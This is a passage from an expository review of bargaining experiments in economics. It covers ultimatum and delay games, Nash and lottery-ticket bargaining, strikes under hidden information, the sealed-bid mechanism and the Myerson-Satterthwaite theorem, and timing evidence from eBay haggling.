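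It is less certain how much of the gap comes from limited computation and how much from fairness. By simple subtraction, replacing the human partner with a robot removes about a third of the 86-cent gap between $2.11 and the equilibrium offer of $1.25, and training removes the rest. The 1998 version accordingly attributes most of the gap to limited computation and some to fairness, whereas Crawford attributes roughly half to each. But the robot treatment removes both concerns about fairness and any doubt about whether the partner can think ahead. A selfish player who understands the game perfectly might still offer a human more than $1.25, in case the human does not understand it and refuses.

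Another treatment, in which trained players bargained with untrained ones, suggests that such doubts matter. Offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. Trained players understood the game but could not impose the equilibrium on untrained players. Some of the remaining generosity may have come from fairness and some from caution, so this treatment cannot settle the division either.

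### Why the type of delay matters

Longer games have produced both striking failures and striking successes for the theory, and Zwick and Mak set out to explain why. In an experiment by Eythan Weg and colleagues, pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels in a game with no fixed end, and each player had a different discount factor. With discount factors *d*₁ and *d*₂, Rubinstein's theory gives the first mover a share of

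(1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

In theory, the first mover should get 91% when the first mover's discount factor is 0.90 and the second mover's is 0.50, but 18% when the factors are swapped. In the experiment, average final offers gave first movers less in the first case than in the second. A model in which players aimed for equal amounts of money fitted much better.

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues changed the cost of delay to a fixed sum per round. When two players were dividing 30 shekels, for example, one might lose 0.1 shekels per round and the other 2.5. In equilibrium, the player with the lower cost gets everything if that player moves first. This prediction is as lopsided as the prediction for the ultimatum game, but with experience the low-cost players generally got what the theory predicted.

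Weg and Zwick tested whether the difference from the ultimatum game arose because the responder there can end the bargaining. Pairs divided $20, with delay costs of $2.00 for one player and $0.10 for the other. Some pairs also had the option to quit, which left both players with nothing but their accumulated costs. In theory the option should make no difference, because quitting is never worthwhile. But when pairs played for the third time and the low-cost player moved first, that player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the option and in none of the games with it. High-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

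Zwick and Mak conjecture that the same person may exploit an advantage in one setting and resist inequality in another, depending on where the advantage comes from and how much fairness costs. Resistance is expensive for a high-cost player who cannot leave the negotiation, because each further refusal costs $2.00. The conjecture fits these experiments, but Zwick and Mak developed it after seeing the results.

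### Recent models of limited thinking

Economists have since tried to build limited thinking into formal models of games with several moves. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which a later section explains, players think different numbers of steps ahead and each expects the others to think fewer. The simplest type, level 0, chooses at random. Related models assume that each player is certain of the other's level, which causes a problem when the other makes a move that nobody at that level would make.

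In Lin and Palfrey's (2024) *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, players start with beliefs about how likely others are to be at each lower level of reasoning, and revise those beliefs after every move. In bargaining, a very strange offer would make a player more confident that the proposer was choosing at random. The model also predicts that the way an experimenter collects decisions can change what players choose, even when the payoffs stay the same.

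The centipede game illustrates how play can depend on whether people decide move by move or choose a plan in advance. Two players take turns either to take the larger part of a growing pie, which ends the game, or to pass. Under backward induction, the first player takes at once. Suppose a player has up to three turns and chooses at random. Deciding move by move, that player takes on the first turn with probability 1/2. Choosing a plan in advance, the player has four options (take on the first, second or third turn, or never) and picks the first with probability 1/4. More sophisticated players anticipate this and also stop earlier in the move-by-move version. In data from four centipede games, the difference appeared in the three where the model predicted it and was absent from the fourth.

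Lin (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, tested the same idea with a puzzle about dirty faces. Two players see each other's face but not their own, and learn when at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a dirty face should wait. If the other player also waits, the first can infer that their own face is dirty too, because otherwise the other would have spoken up at once. This inference is risky if the other player may be acting at random. Lin's subjects behaved differently when they played period by period than when they chose a complete plan in advance. The model predicted this difference and fitted the data better than two rival models.

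Researchers still disagree about the right model. In *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, Battigalli narrows Lin and Palfrey's result by showing that planning in advance changes the prediction only when the experimenter merges plans that lead to the same outcomes. Schipper and Zhou's *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) proposes a different model of how players revise their beliefs. It suggests that this model may suit unfamiliar games, while Lin and Palfrey's may suit games where people have been able to learn how others think.

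Neither approach directly explains why so many bargainers ignored the later boxes. In Lin and Palfrey's model, everyone above level 0 considers the whole game and is mistaken only about the other players. Jeevant Rampal's 2022 model, which they also discuss, is closer to the bargaining evidence. Its players look only a fixed number of stages ahead and are unsure how far others look, so a player who looks only one round ahead has no reason to open the third box.

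Small stakes are unlikely to fully explain this short-sightedness. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022; final version 2026) examined more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*. Contestants play a game that can be solved by backward induction, but they departed from the solution even with large prizes at stake.

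## Free-form bargaining, hidden information and strikes

Most real negotiations have no fixed rounds. Either side can make an offer, withdraw it or stay silent at any time, and often the only firm rule is a deadline. Economists call this unstructured bargaining, and most early bargaining experiments used it.

The main theory those experimenters had to test was John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950. It predicts the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains in utility, regardless of the order of offers. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a simple test by Nydegger and Owen. Ten pairs each divided 60 poker chips, worth one cent apiece to one player and two cents to the other. If utility is the same as money, the product is largest when each player takes 30 chips, which pays them 30 and 60 cents. All ten pairs instead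 gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth less, so both earned 40 cents.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

This result was inconclusive because people's utility may not rise in proportion to their money. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem in 1979 by having players bargain over lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets has a 40% chance of winning a cash prize and otherwise gets nothing. Since each player has only two possible outcomes, attitudes to risk cannot, in theory, affect the bargaining. Nash's solution then predicts an equal split of the tickets, even if one player's prize is larger, and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

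In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, and the players exchanged typed messages and proposals from separate computer terminals. Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got, on average, a share of the tickets 35 percentage points larger than the other player's. A 50-point lead would have equalised their expected winnings, since 75% of $1.25 equals 25% of $3.75. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that agreements in such games fell into two clusters, one near equal tickets and one near equal expected money. These two divisions are focal points, meaning outcomes that stand out enough for each player to expect the other to settle on them.

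In 1981, Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan tested whether knowing the prizes mattered only because it gave players more to argue about. They stated the prizes in chips, and some players knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. These players could make the same arguments about chips that earlier players had made about dollars, yet they still split the tickets about equally. A claim to a larger share seems to work only if it rests on a comparison that both players take seriously.

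Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied what each player knew about the prizes. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so a 20–80 split of the tickets would give each an expected $4. This split became a focal point only when the $5 player knew both prizes.

### Why some pairs failed to agree

Any split that gives both players some tickets is better for both than no deal, so in theory every pair should agree. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, put the usual rate of disagreement in such games at 10–20%. The range was wider in Roth and Murnighan's experiment, from 8% to 33% across its eight versions, according to the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*. The rate was highest when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player knew only their own, and neither knew how much the other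 knew. The $20 player could then honestly doubt that the other's prize was only $5, and the $5 player could easily mistake the doubt for a tactic.

The $5 players who held out for more were not necessarily making a mistake. Roth compared the versions in which each player was unsure what the other knew. The $5 players who knew both prizes won better terms but reached agreement less often. These effects cancelled out, so they would have earned no more by bargaining like the $5 players who knew only their own prize.

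Many of the disagreements arose because each player favoured the focal point that suited them. A player with a $20 prize can sincerely think it fair to split the tickets equally, while a player with a $5 prize can sincerely prefer to equalise the money. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, including Camerer, studied this self-serving bias in the 1990s using documents from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Subjects played one side, guessed what the judge had awarded, and tried to negotiate a settlement. Although both sides had read the same documents and could earn a bonus for an accurate guess, the plaintiffs guessed much higher awards than the defendants. More than a quarter of the pairs failed to settle. When subjects learned their role only after reading the documents, the guesses were closer together and nearly all pairs settled.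 The bias therefore seems to arise mostly while people take in the evidence, so telling them afterwards to bargain more reasonably may not help much.

Past experience also affects what bargainers hold out for. In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) had subjects play 25 ticket games with prizes of $40 and $10. For the first 15 games, subjects played against a computer that steered some of them towards equal tickets and others towards equal money. They then played each other, and could see how their opponent had fared in the last five games against the computer. Subjects with different expectations got different payoffs, although the game was the same. The experimenters told subjects that the computers were people, a deception that most economists would now avoid.

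In 1988 Roth, Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker pointed out that the large majority of agreements in these experiments came just before the deadline. This deadline effect has turned up in many later experiments. Players lose nothing by waiting as long as they agree before time runs out, whereas an early concession may encourage the other side to hold out for another, so each player has a reason to let the other concede first.

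### Why hidden information can cause strikes

*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* names biased judgement and private information as two prominent explanations for failed negotiations. For example, a firm usually knows more about its profits than the union does. If the firm says it can't afford a pay rise, the union cannot simply believe it, because a profitable firm would say the same. But a profitable firm loses more from a strike, so a firm's willingness to endure one gives the union some evidence that there is little to share.

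Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher developed and tested a theory of this kind in 1991, with two possible sizes of pie. Camerer and colleagues extended it to any number of sizes. In their game, an informed player knows the size of the pie and an uninformed player knows only how likely each size is. They bargain over how much the uninformed player gets, and the informed player keeps the rest. If time runs out before they agree, both get nothing, which counts as a strike.

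Free-form bargaining has no fixed order of moves, so the theory can't use backward induction. It relies instead on the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson set out in 1979. In its thought experiment, the informed player reports the size of the pie to a neutral mediator instead of bargaining. The mediator knows how the pair would have bargained over a pie of each size and applies the result for the reported size, so an honest report leads to the same chance of a strike and the same average payoffs as bargaining. If the informed player could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained in the real bargaining by acting as if the pie were a different size, and their behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. So in any equilibrium, whatever the rules of the bargaining, the informed player does at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying.

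This requirement is enough to show how strikes must vary with the pie. Take a small pie *S* and a large pie *L*. Let *g* be the probability of a deal and *x* the uninformed player's average payoff, counting strikes as zero. With the small pie, an honest informed player earns *g*ₛ*S* − *x*ₛ on average, and one who pretends that the pie is large earns *g*ₗ*S* − *x*ₗ. Honesty must pay with both pies:

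*g*ₛ*S* − *x*ₛ ≥ *g*ₗ*S* − *x*ₗ

*g*ₗ*L* − *x*ₗ ≥ *g*ₛ*L* − *x*ₛ

Adding these together removes the *x* terms and leaves

(*g*ₗ − *g*ₛ)(*L* − *S*) ≥ 0

Since *L* is greater than *S*, the deal rate for the large pie must be at least as high as the rate for the small one. Strikes should therefore become rarer as the pie grows. (One sentence in the published paper's abstract has this the wrong way round, but the proof and the data both point to fewer strikes.)

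The same two inequalities show that the uninformed player's average payoff cannot fall as the pie grows, and that it must be the same for any two pies that never lead to strikes. A pair therefore cannot always split $5 and $6 pies equally without striking, because the informed player would claim that a $6 pie was $5.

### When a strike is efficient

Given that the informed player can lie, a rate of strikes is efficient if no other arrangement would help one player, at any size of pie, without hurting someone else. Strikes can be efficient in this limited sense even though each one destroys the whole pie.

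Suppose the pie is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from $1 to $6, and the deal rate for the $1 pie rises by ten percentage points. An informed player with $1 could pay up to 10 cents more on average for this. But an informed player with $2 would now be more tempted to claim that the pie was $1, because the extra deals would be worth 20 cents to them and cost only 10. To remove the temptation, the uninformed player has to accept 10 cents less when the pie is $2, and also for every larger pie, or players with those pies would claim to have $2. The uninformed player gains 10 cents one time in six and loses 10 cents five times in six, so fewer strikes over the $1 pie would leave them worse off.

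For a $4 pie, the same change would gain the uninformed player 40 cents one time in six and lose them 10 cents two times in six. Strikes over $4 are therefore a waste. In general, strikes over a pie are efficient if

(this pie) / (next larger pie) < Pr(at least the next pie) / Pr(at least this pie)

For the six pies, the two sides are:

| Pie | This pie ÷ next pie | Ratio of probabilities | Are strikes efficient? |
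|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/2 | 5/6 | Yes |
| $2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | Yes |
| $3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | Borderline |
| $4 | 4/5 | 2/3 | No |
| $5 | 5/6 | 1/2 | No |

Strikes over the largest pie are never efficient, because nobody has a larger pie to hide.

In Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher's version with two pies, strikes over the small pie are efficient if the ratio of the small pie to the large one is less than the probability of the large pie. If the pies are $2 and $6 and equally likely, strikes over the $2 pie are efficient because 1/3 is less than 1/2. If they are $4 and $6, no strikes are efficient because 2/3 is more than 1/2. Subjects could send each other any messages they liked, and the results broadly agreed with the theory.

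### Six pies and ten seconds

Camerer and colleagues tested the theory on 110 subjects at Caltech and the University of California, Los Angeles, using the six pies above. Each subject stayed either informed or uninformed for all 120 rounds and had a new anonymous partner in each. Both players had two seconds to choose an opening position on a scale showing what the uninformed player would get, without seeing each other's choice. They then had ten seconds to move their positions as often as they liked, but could not exchange words. They made a deal if their positions matched for a second and a half. After each round, both players learned the true size of the pie.

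The theory so far does not give exact deal rates. To get them, the researchers assumed that players treat an equal split as a focal point and use it wherever the honesty requirement allows. Since equal splits and efficiency conflict, they worked out two equilibria.

The first puts efficiency ahead of equality. There are no strikes over $4, $5 or $6, so the uninformed player must get the same amount from all three, which is $2 (half of $4). An informed player with $4 then keeps $2. By claiming the pie was $3, they would pay $1.50 and keep $2.50, but only if there was a deal. They gain nothing by lying as long as the deal rate for a $3 pie is no more than 2 ÷ 2.5, or 4/5. The same calculation gives maximum deal rates of 3/5 for $2 and 2/5 for $1.

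The other equilibrium has equal splits for every pie, so only the $6 pie can be free of strikes. An informed player with $6 keeps $3, and would keep $3.50 after claiming $5, so the deal rate for $5 is 3 ÷ 3.5, or 6/7. It falls by another 1/7 with each smaller pie. The observed results were:

| Pie | Deal rate if efficiency comes first | Deal rate if equal splits come first | Observed deal rate | Uninformed player's average share of a deal |
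|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.42 | $0.63 |
| $2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.48 | $1.05 |
| $3 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | $1.44 |
| $4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.69 | $1.77 |
| $5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.73 | $1.93 |
| $6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | $2.13 |

The deal rate rose with every step in the pie, as it must if informed players are to have no incentive to understate its size, and so did the uninformed player's payoff. Informed players with large pies had little reason to understate them. Counting strikes as zero, an informed player with $6 earned about $3.13 a round. Bargaining as if the pie were $5 would have lowered the payment to the uninformed player but caused more strikes, for an average of about $2.97. Informed players with small pies, however, could have gained by understating them. An informed player with $2 earned about 46 cents and could have earned about 58 by bargaining as if the pie were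 $1.

The exact predictions were less accurate, and statistical tests rejected both equilibria. From $2 to $4 the deal rates were close to the equal-split prediction. But overall they rose by only about 9 percentage points per dollar, compared with a predicted 14 in the equal-split equilibrium and 20 (up to $4) in the efficient one. Nearly a fifth of games over $6 ended in a strike, although both equilibria predict none. Experience hardly helped, since 17% of these games still ended in a strike in the last 20 rounds.

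The divisions of money looked like a mixture of the two equilibria. Equal splits were the most common result for pies up to $4, where both equilibria predict them. For $5 and $6 pies, 31% of deals gave the uninformed player $2, as in the efficient equilibrium, and 19% were equal splits. The uninformed player's average share rose more slowly above $4 but did not level off.

Some uninformed players may have caused strikes by holding out for half of the largest pie. Their most common opening demand, in 31% of games, was $3, which is more than half of every pie except the $6 one. The short time limit may also have contributed, although pilot games with longer limits gave similar results.

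Giving the uninformed player more information might not solve the problem. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2021) had buyers and sellers negotiate over three items at once, and varied how much they knew about each other's values. Better information often led to more agreements when there was little to gain from trade, but to fewer when there was a lot to gain, because people took more risks and disagreed about what was fair. The two effects cancelled out. In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023) likewise found that when players in an ultimatum game had less information, offers were less generous and responders accepted more unfair ones. Equal splits were still common in Camerer, Nave and Smith's game, perhaps because both players learned the size of the pie after each round and the informed player did not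 want to be caught lying.

### Predicting strikes from early offers

In the theory, only the size of the pie affects the chance of a strike. Camerer and colleagues therefore reasoned that, in equilibrium, the way a pair bargained should not help predict a strike once the size of the pie is known. They tested this with 34 features of play, such as the current gap between the two positions, the time since the last move and which player moved first.

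They used LASSO, a form of penalised regression. An ordinary logistic regression gives each feature a weight, and chooses the weights that best fit past games. With dozens of features, some of these weights will reflect chance patterns in the data. LASSO deducts a penalty that grows with the total size of the weights, so features drop out if they don't improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty. The researchers fitted the model to seven of their eight sessions, predicted the results of the remaining one, and repeated this for each session in turn.

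The researchers predicted strikes at every second from the first to the eighth, for pairs who had not yet agreed. One model used only the pie, another only the features of play, and a third used both. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model would assign a higher risk of a strike to a randomly chosen game that ended in one than to a randomly chosen game that ended in a deal. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. After the first two seconds, the features predicted strikes about as well as the pie did. The model that used both was more accurate than the one that used the pie alone at every second. None of the models was very accurate, and the researchers' chart of the scores goes no higher than 0.75.

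Unsurprisingly, a wide gap between positions was one of the best predictors of the result. Opening positions also helped to predict it late in the game, even after allowing for current positions. A generous opening offer from the informed player made a deal more likely, mainly when the uninformed player had opened with a low demand. Frequent moves by the informed player predicted a deal as early as two seconds into the game. Positions equal to half of a possible pie also predicted a deal, unless the players had chosen halves of different pies, which is the clash of focal points that Roth had described.

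High opening demands seem to have been a poor tactic. For each additional dollar demanded, the chance of a deal was about five percentage points lower, and the uninformed player got only 3.5 cents more when there was a deal. An average deal paid that player $1.49, so each extra dollar demanded cost about 7 cents a round in lost deals and brought in only about 2 cents through better terms. The high demands may not have caused these differences, however, since stubborn people may both open high and refuse to compromise later.

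The researchers suggested that such predictions could help bargainers change course in time to avoid a strike. This might work for strikes that result from clumsy bargaining. But according to their theory, some strikes over small pies stop informed players from understating large ones, so a mediator who prevented those strikes would make lying more attractive.

Camerer, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment at National Taiwan University in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments* (2020), published as a book chapter in 2022. Deal rates again rose with the size of the pie and averaged 62–66%, compared with 61% in California. One session with five times the stakes and another with subjects who had played before gave similar results. In each of six sessions, the informed players were all women or all men. Pairs with an informed woman agreed slightly more often, but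 the evidence for a difference was weak.

The features of play again predicted strikes better than chance, and opening positions mattered more than before. This time, adding the size of the pie to the features did not improve the predictions significantly. The researchers recalculated the weights from the Taiwanese sessions, although the chapter presents this as a test of the original model on new data. The result therefore shows that the method works in a second population, but not that weights from California can predict strikes in Taiwan. Camerer, Chen and colleagues called the accuracy modest and suggested adding what bargainers write or say to each other to the features. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher had recorded their subjects' messages in an earlier experiment but never analysed them, because treating messages as moves made the game too complicated to solve.

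## Haggling over a price when both sides hide their values

When two people haggle over a second-hand car, the buyer hides the most they would pay and the seller hides the least they would take, so neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. In the strike experiments, only one player had private information, and that player knew how much was at stake.

### The sealed-bid mechanism

Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a simple version of this problem in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). A buyer and a seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade, and there is no second round.

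Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Every worthwhile trade would happen if both sides named honest prices, but each can earn more by what economists call shading, which means bidding below one's true value or asking above one's true cost. If the seller asks exactly *c*, a buyer with a value of 0.9 earns about 0.20 on average by bidding 0.9 and 0.27 by bidding 0.6, because the lower bid loses some trades but makes the rest cheaper.

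How much to shade depends on how much the other side shades. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which both sides use straight-line rules:

bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

To check the buyer's rule, suppose a buyer raises a bid *b* very slightly. The increase wins a few more trades, each worth *v* − *b*. The buyer also pays half the increase on every trade that would have happened anyway. Under the seller's rule, asks are spread evenly upwards from 1/4, so the gain and the loss balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2. Solving for *b* gives the buyer's rule, and the same reasoning gives the seller's.

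A buyer with value *v* = 0.9 bids 0.683 and a seller with cost *c* = 0.4 asks 0.517, so they trade at 0.60. If the buyer's value is 0.6, the buyer bids only 0.483. This is below the seller's ask, so they do not trade, although the good is worth 0.2 more to the buyer than to the seller.

In this equilibrium, the players trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the players still collect 84% of the possible gains.

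The game has many other equilibria. In one, the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, so they never trade, yet neither could gain by changing only their own price. In another, both name 1/2 whenever they would not lose money by trading at that price, and they collect 75% of the possible gains.

### Why some good trades must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can recover all the lost trades. The theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good, with possible values spread continuously over overlapping ranges. If both can walk away and no outsider puts in money, no trading rule has an equilibrium in which they trade whenever the buyer's value is higher and never when it is lower.

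The proof uses the revelation principle, as the theory of strikes did. Both players report their values to a mediator, who arranges every worthwhile trade. With values from 0 to 1, a buyer with a value of 0.60 then trades 60% of the time. A buyer with a value of 0.61 could claim 0.60, trade just as often at the same prices, and gain 0.01 more from each trade, or 0.006 on average. To prevent this lie, the mediator must leave the second buyer at least 0.006 better off than the first. These steps add up from a value of zero, so a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

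Sellers need another 1/6 on average for the same reason, which makes 1/3 in total. But making every worthwhile trade creates an average gain of only 1/6. The mediator can't pay both sides enough to be honest out of the gains from trade, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

Ruling out the least valuable trades weakens the incentive to lie, because a buyer who understates their value then trades less often. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when both values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best compromise is to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This is what happens in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. No other rules can produce higher average gains in equilibrium, even if they allow many rounds of offers or any amount of talk.

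The theorem does not cover every sale. If the buyer's value is certain to exceed the seller's cost, a fixed price between the two ranges makes trade efficient. Efficient trade can also be possible when only a few values can occur. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is 1 or 4, the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 achieves every worthwhile trade. They also assumed that the players do not mind risk and that their wealth does not change what the good is worth to them. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two people can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if the effects of wealth are large enough.

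### Shading in the laboratory

In *The sealed-bid mechanism* (1989), Radner and Schotter tested the mechanism in eight experiments. Their subjects captured a large portion of the gains from trade, and their behaviour was qualitatively consistent with the equilibrium with straight-line rules, one of many possible equilibria. Daniel, Seale and Rapoport ran further experiments in 1998. Camerer and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that the main predictions hold "surprisingly well" when players can make only a single offer.

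*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) reanalyses an experiment that James Parco and Amnon Rapoport published in 2004. Sellers' costs ran from 0 to 100 and buyers' values from 0 to 200, and subjects played 50 rounds with changing partners. With these ranges, the straight-line equilibrium has a bend. Buyers with low values should bid their full value, those in the middle should shade their bids by more as their value rises, and those with values above 150 should all bid about 117. Buyers' bids flattened out as values rose, but less sharply than predicted. The number of deals was 69% of the number of worthwhile trades, close to the predicted 67%.

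Daniel, Seale and Rapoport proposed a simple account of how students might learn to play without working out these equations. A buyer who makes a deal sees that a lower bid might have worked, and bids further below their value next time. A buyer who misses a profitable deal bids closer to their value, and the correction is larger when the missed profit was larger. If the ask was above the buyer's value, the buyer had nothing to gain and does not adjust. Parco and Murphy fitted this model to each subject's play and found that missed deals had a stronger effect than completed ones, and that both sides became slightly less aggressive with experience.

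### Paying people to be honest

People may shade because they understand that it increases their profit, or they may do it automatically, out of a habit of haggling. An ordinary sealed-bid experiment cannot separate these explanations, since both lead to shading. Parco and Rapoport therefore tested a version in which shading never increases profit.

They used a bonus procedure devised by Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour. Whenever a buyer and a seller make a deal, the experimenter gives each of them half the difference between the bid *b* and the ask *s*. The buyer then earns

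*v* − (*b* + *s*)/2 + (*b* − *s*)/2 = *v* − *s*

and the seller earns *b* − *c*. A player's own price now affects only whether they trade. A buyer with a value of 80 who bids 70 loses every deal with an ask between 70 and 80, each of which would have made money, and gets no discount on the others. Bidding above 80 could only add deals that lose money. Honesty is the best policy whatever the other player does. If both are honest, the bonuses add up to *v* − *c* per deal. For values from 0 to 1, this averages 1/6 over all pairs, which is the smallest subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows.

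Most subjects kept shading their offers. Parco and Rapoport suspected that some had not understood the payoffs, so Parco and Murphy repeated the experiment with 40 new students and simpler instructions. The new instructions left out the bonus and the midpoint price, gave the formulas *v* − *s* and *b* − *c*, and stated explicitly that subjects' own offers would not affect what they earned from a deal. The game was otherwise identical.

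| | No bonus | Bonus | Bonus with simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' bids that were exactly honest | 10% | 17% | 31% |
| Buyers' bids shaded by more than 5 | 68% | 57% | 45% |
| Sellers' asks that were exactly honest | 3% | 11% | 22% |
| Sellers' asks shaded by more than 5 | 81% | 61% | 41% |
| Deals as a share of worthwhile trades | 69% | 79% | 89% |

Parco and Murphy suggested that people may have a "hard wired" tendency to misrepresent their values when they bargain. They thought confusion was an increasingly unlikely explanation because the new instructions were so explicit. But rewording the instructions raised honesty at least as much as introducing the bonus had, so many of the original subjects probably had misunderstood the game. Some of the buyers' shading also didn't risk losing a deal with an honest seller. No seller's cost exceeded 100, so a buyer with a value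 of 150 could safely bid 100, and some buyers seem to have done this to limit the seller's earnings.

Shading also lost subjects little money. Parco and Murphy calculated what each player would have earned by being honest while everyone else played as they actually did. Total earnings would have been about 7% higher under the original instructions and only 3% higher under the simpler ones. Subjects therefore had little reason to notice the loss, which weakens the case for a hard-wired explanation of shading.

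The bonus has practical drawbacks too. With the simpler instructions, it made up 41% of the subjects' earnings. It also rewards collusion. If the buyer always bids 200 and the seller always asks 0, they always trade and the experimenter pays them 200 in bonuses, even when the good is worth more to the seller. Three sellers often asked for less than their cost, apparently to encourage such collusion.

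### Talking before trading

People trade more when they can talk. Camerer and colleagues report that in experiments where both sides have private information, including one that Kathleen Valley and co-authors published in 2002, players who could meet face to face or exchange messages agreed more often than theory predicts. Disagreements were more common when each player could make only one offer.

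This is surprising because talk should not help selfish players get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Any buyer can claim to have only $60 to spend, so the seller has no reason to believe it. If pairs who talk do better than any equilibrium allows, some of them must be more honest or more trusting than the theory assumes. (False statements about value belong with bluffing, which a later section covers.)

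Loosening the rules in other ways also helps. Bochet and colleagues found that when buyers and sellers negotiated over several items, being able to name a price for a combination of items was critical for reaching agreement. Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, studied a laboratory market in which players made several deals and could hide their bids from each other. Bargaining doubled efficiency compared with a mechanism without it. Some players still lost part of the gains by bargaining too hard for a larger share, and buyers bargained harder than sellers.

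### Cutting the price over time

A seller who does not know what a buyer would pay, like Camerer's rug seller, can start with a high price and lower it. Rapoport, Erev and Zwick (1995) studied this situation in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Buyer-Seller Negotiation with One-Sided Incomplete Information*. The good cost the seller nothing and was worth between $0 and $100 to the buyer, but only the buyer knew the exact value. Only the seller could propose prices. After each refusal, both players' earnings from a later sale shrank by the discount factor *d*.

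In the equilibrium that the researchers tested, the seller multiplies the price by the same fraction *k* after each refusal, where

*k* = (1 − √(1 − *d*)) / *d*

and the opening price is 100*k*√(1 − *d*) dollars. When delay is cheap, buyers can afford to wait for a better price, so the seller has to open low. With *d* = 0.9, a buyer should refuse any price above 32% of their value, and the seller should open at only $24.

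Forty-eight students each played 18 games, half as buyer and half as seller. Sixteen of them returned for two more sessions.

| | *d* = 1/3 | *d* = 2/3 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted opening price | $45 | $37 | $24 |
| Average opening price, first session | $46 | $52 | $61 |
| Average opening price, third session | $38 | $47 | $55 |
| Predicted fraction *k* | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Observed fraction, first session | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

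Opening prices moved in the wrong direction. Sellers asked for more when delay reduced payoffs less, perhaps because they had more time to come down. Experience did not correct this. In the third session, all 16 sellers still opened highest when *d* was 0.9 and lowest when it was 1/3.

Camerer noted that the rate of decline came much closer to the theory, but only the fraction for *d* = 1/3 was statistically indistinguishable from the prediction. By the third session, sellers had stopped cutting the price by a constant fraction and were cutting it by a roughly constant amount, such as $9 a round when *d* was 0.9. Rapoport and colleagues rejected the idea that the equilibrium described their subjects' behaviour. Sellers may have matched the theory in the first session more from a natural habit of making smaller cuts as the price falls than from strategic reasoning.

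Most buyers gave in too early, accepting the first or second price below their value however little they lost by waiting. In 44 of the third-session games with a discount factor (*d*) of 0.9, the buyer would have done best to wait for the fifth price cut, but these games lasted fewer than two cuts on average. The buyers' impatience helped sellers, who earned about $25 a game in the first session at every discount factor. In equilibrium they would have earned $22.50 when *d* was 1/3 and only about $12 when it was 0.9.

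The people who settled early as buyers took risks as sellers by opening high, which counts against risk aversion as the explanation. Rapoport and colleagues suspected a social norm that the owner of a good deserves to gain more from selling it. They did not test this, and buyers may instead have been content with any profit.

### What a slow reply gives away

Bargainers can reveal their values by how long they take to answer an offer. A seller with a fixed plan, such as accepting anything above $70, could reject $69 as quickly as $10. A seller who decides on the spot will probably take longer over the $69, just as responders in the classroom ultimatum games took longest over offers they were nearly indifferent about.

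Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, looked for this pattern in about a million eBay negotiations from 2012 and 2013. Sellers on eBay post a list price, buyers can offer less, and each side has 48 hours to reply. As offers rose from 20% of the list price to the full price, sellers' median time to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8 hours. As offers rose from 0% to 70%, their median time to reject rose from 1.3 hours to 1.8 hours. Buyers who received counteroffers behaved similarly.

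Sellers who get better offers might also differ in how quickly they usually reply, so the researchers made 3,586 offers of their own on trading cards worth about $10 to $20, choosing the amounts partly at random. Sellers again accepted high offers faster and took longer to reject them. The difference in rejection times was about as large as in the older data, but it was statistically significant only when the researchers counted offers that had expired without a reply.

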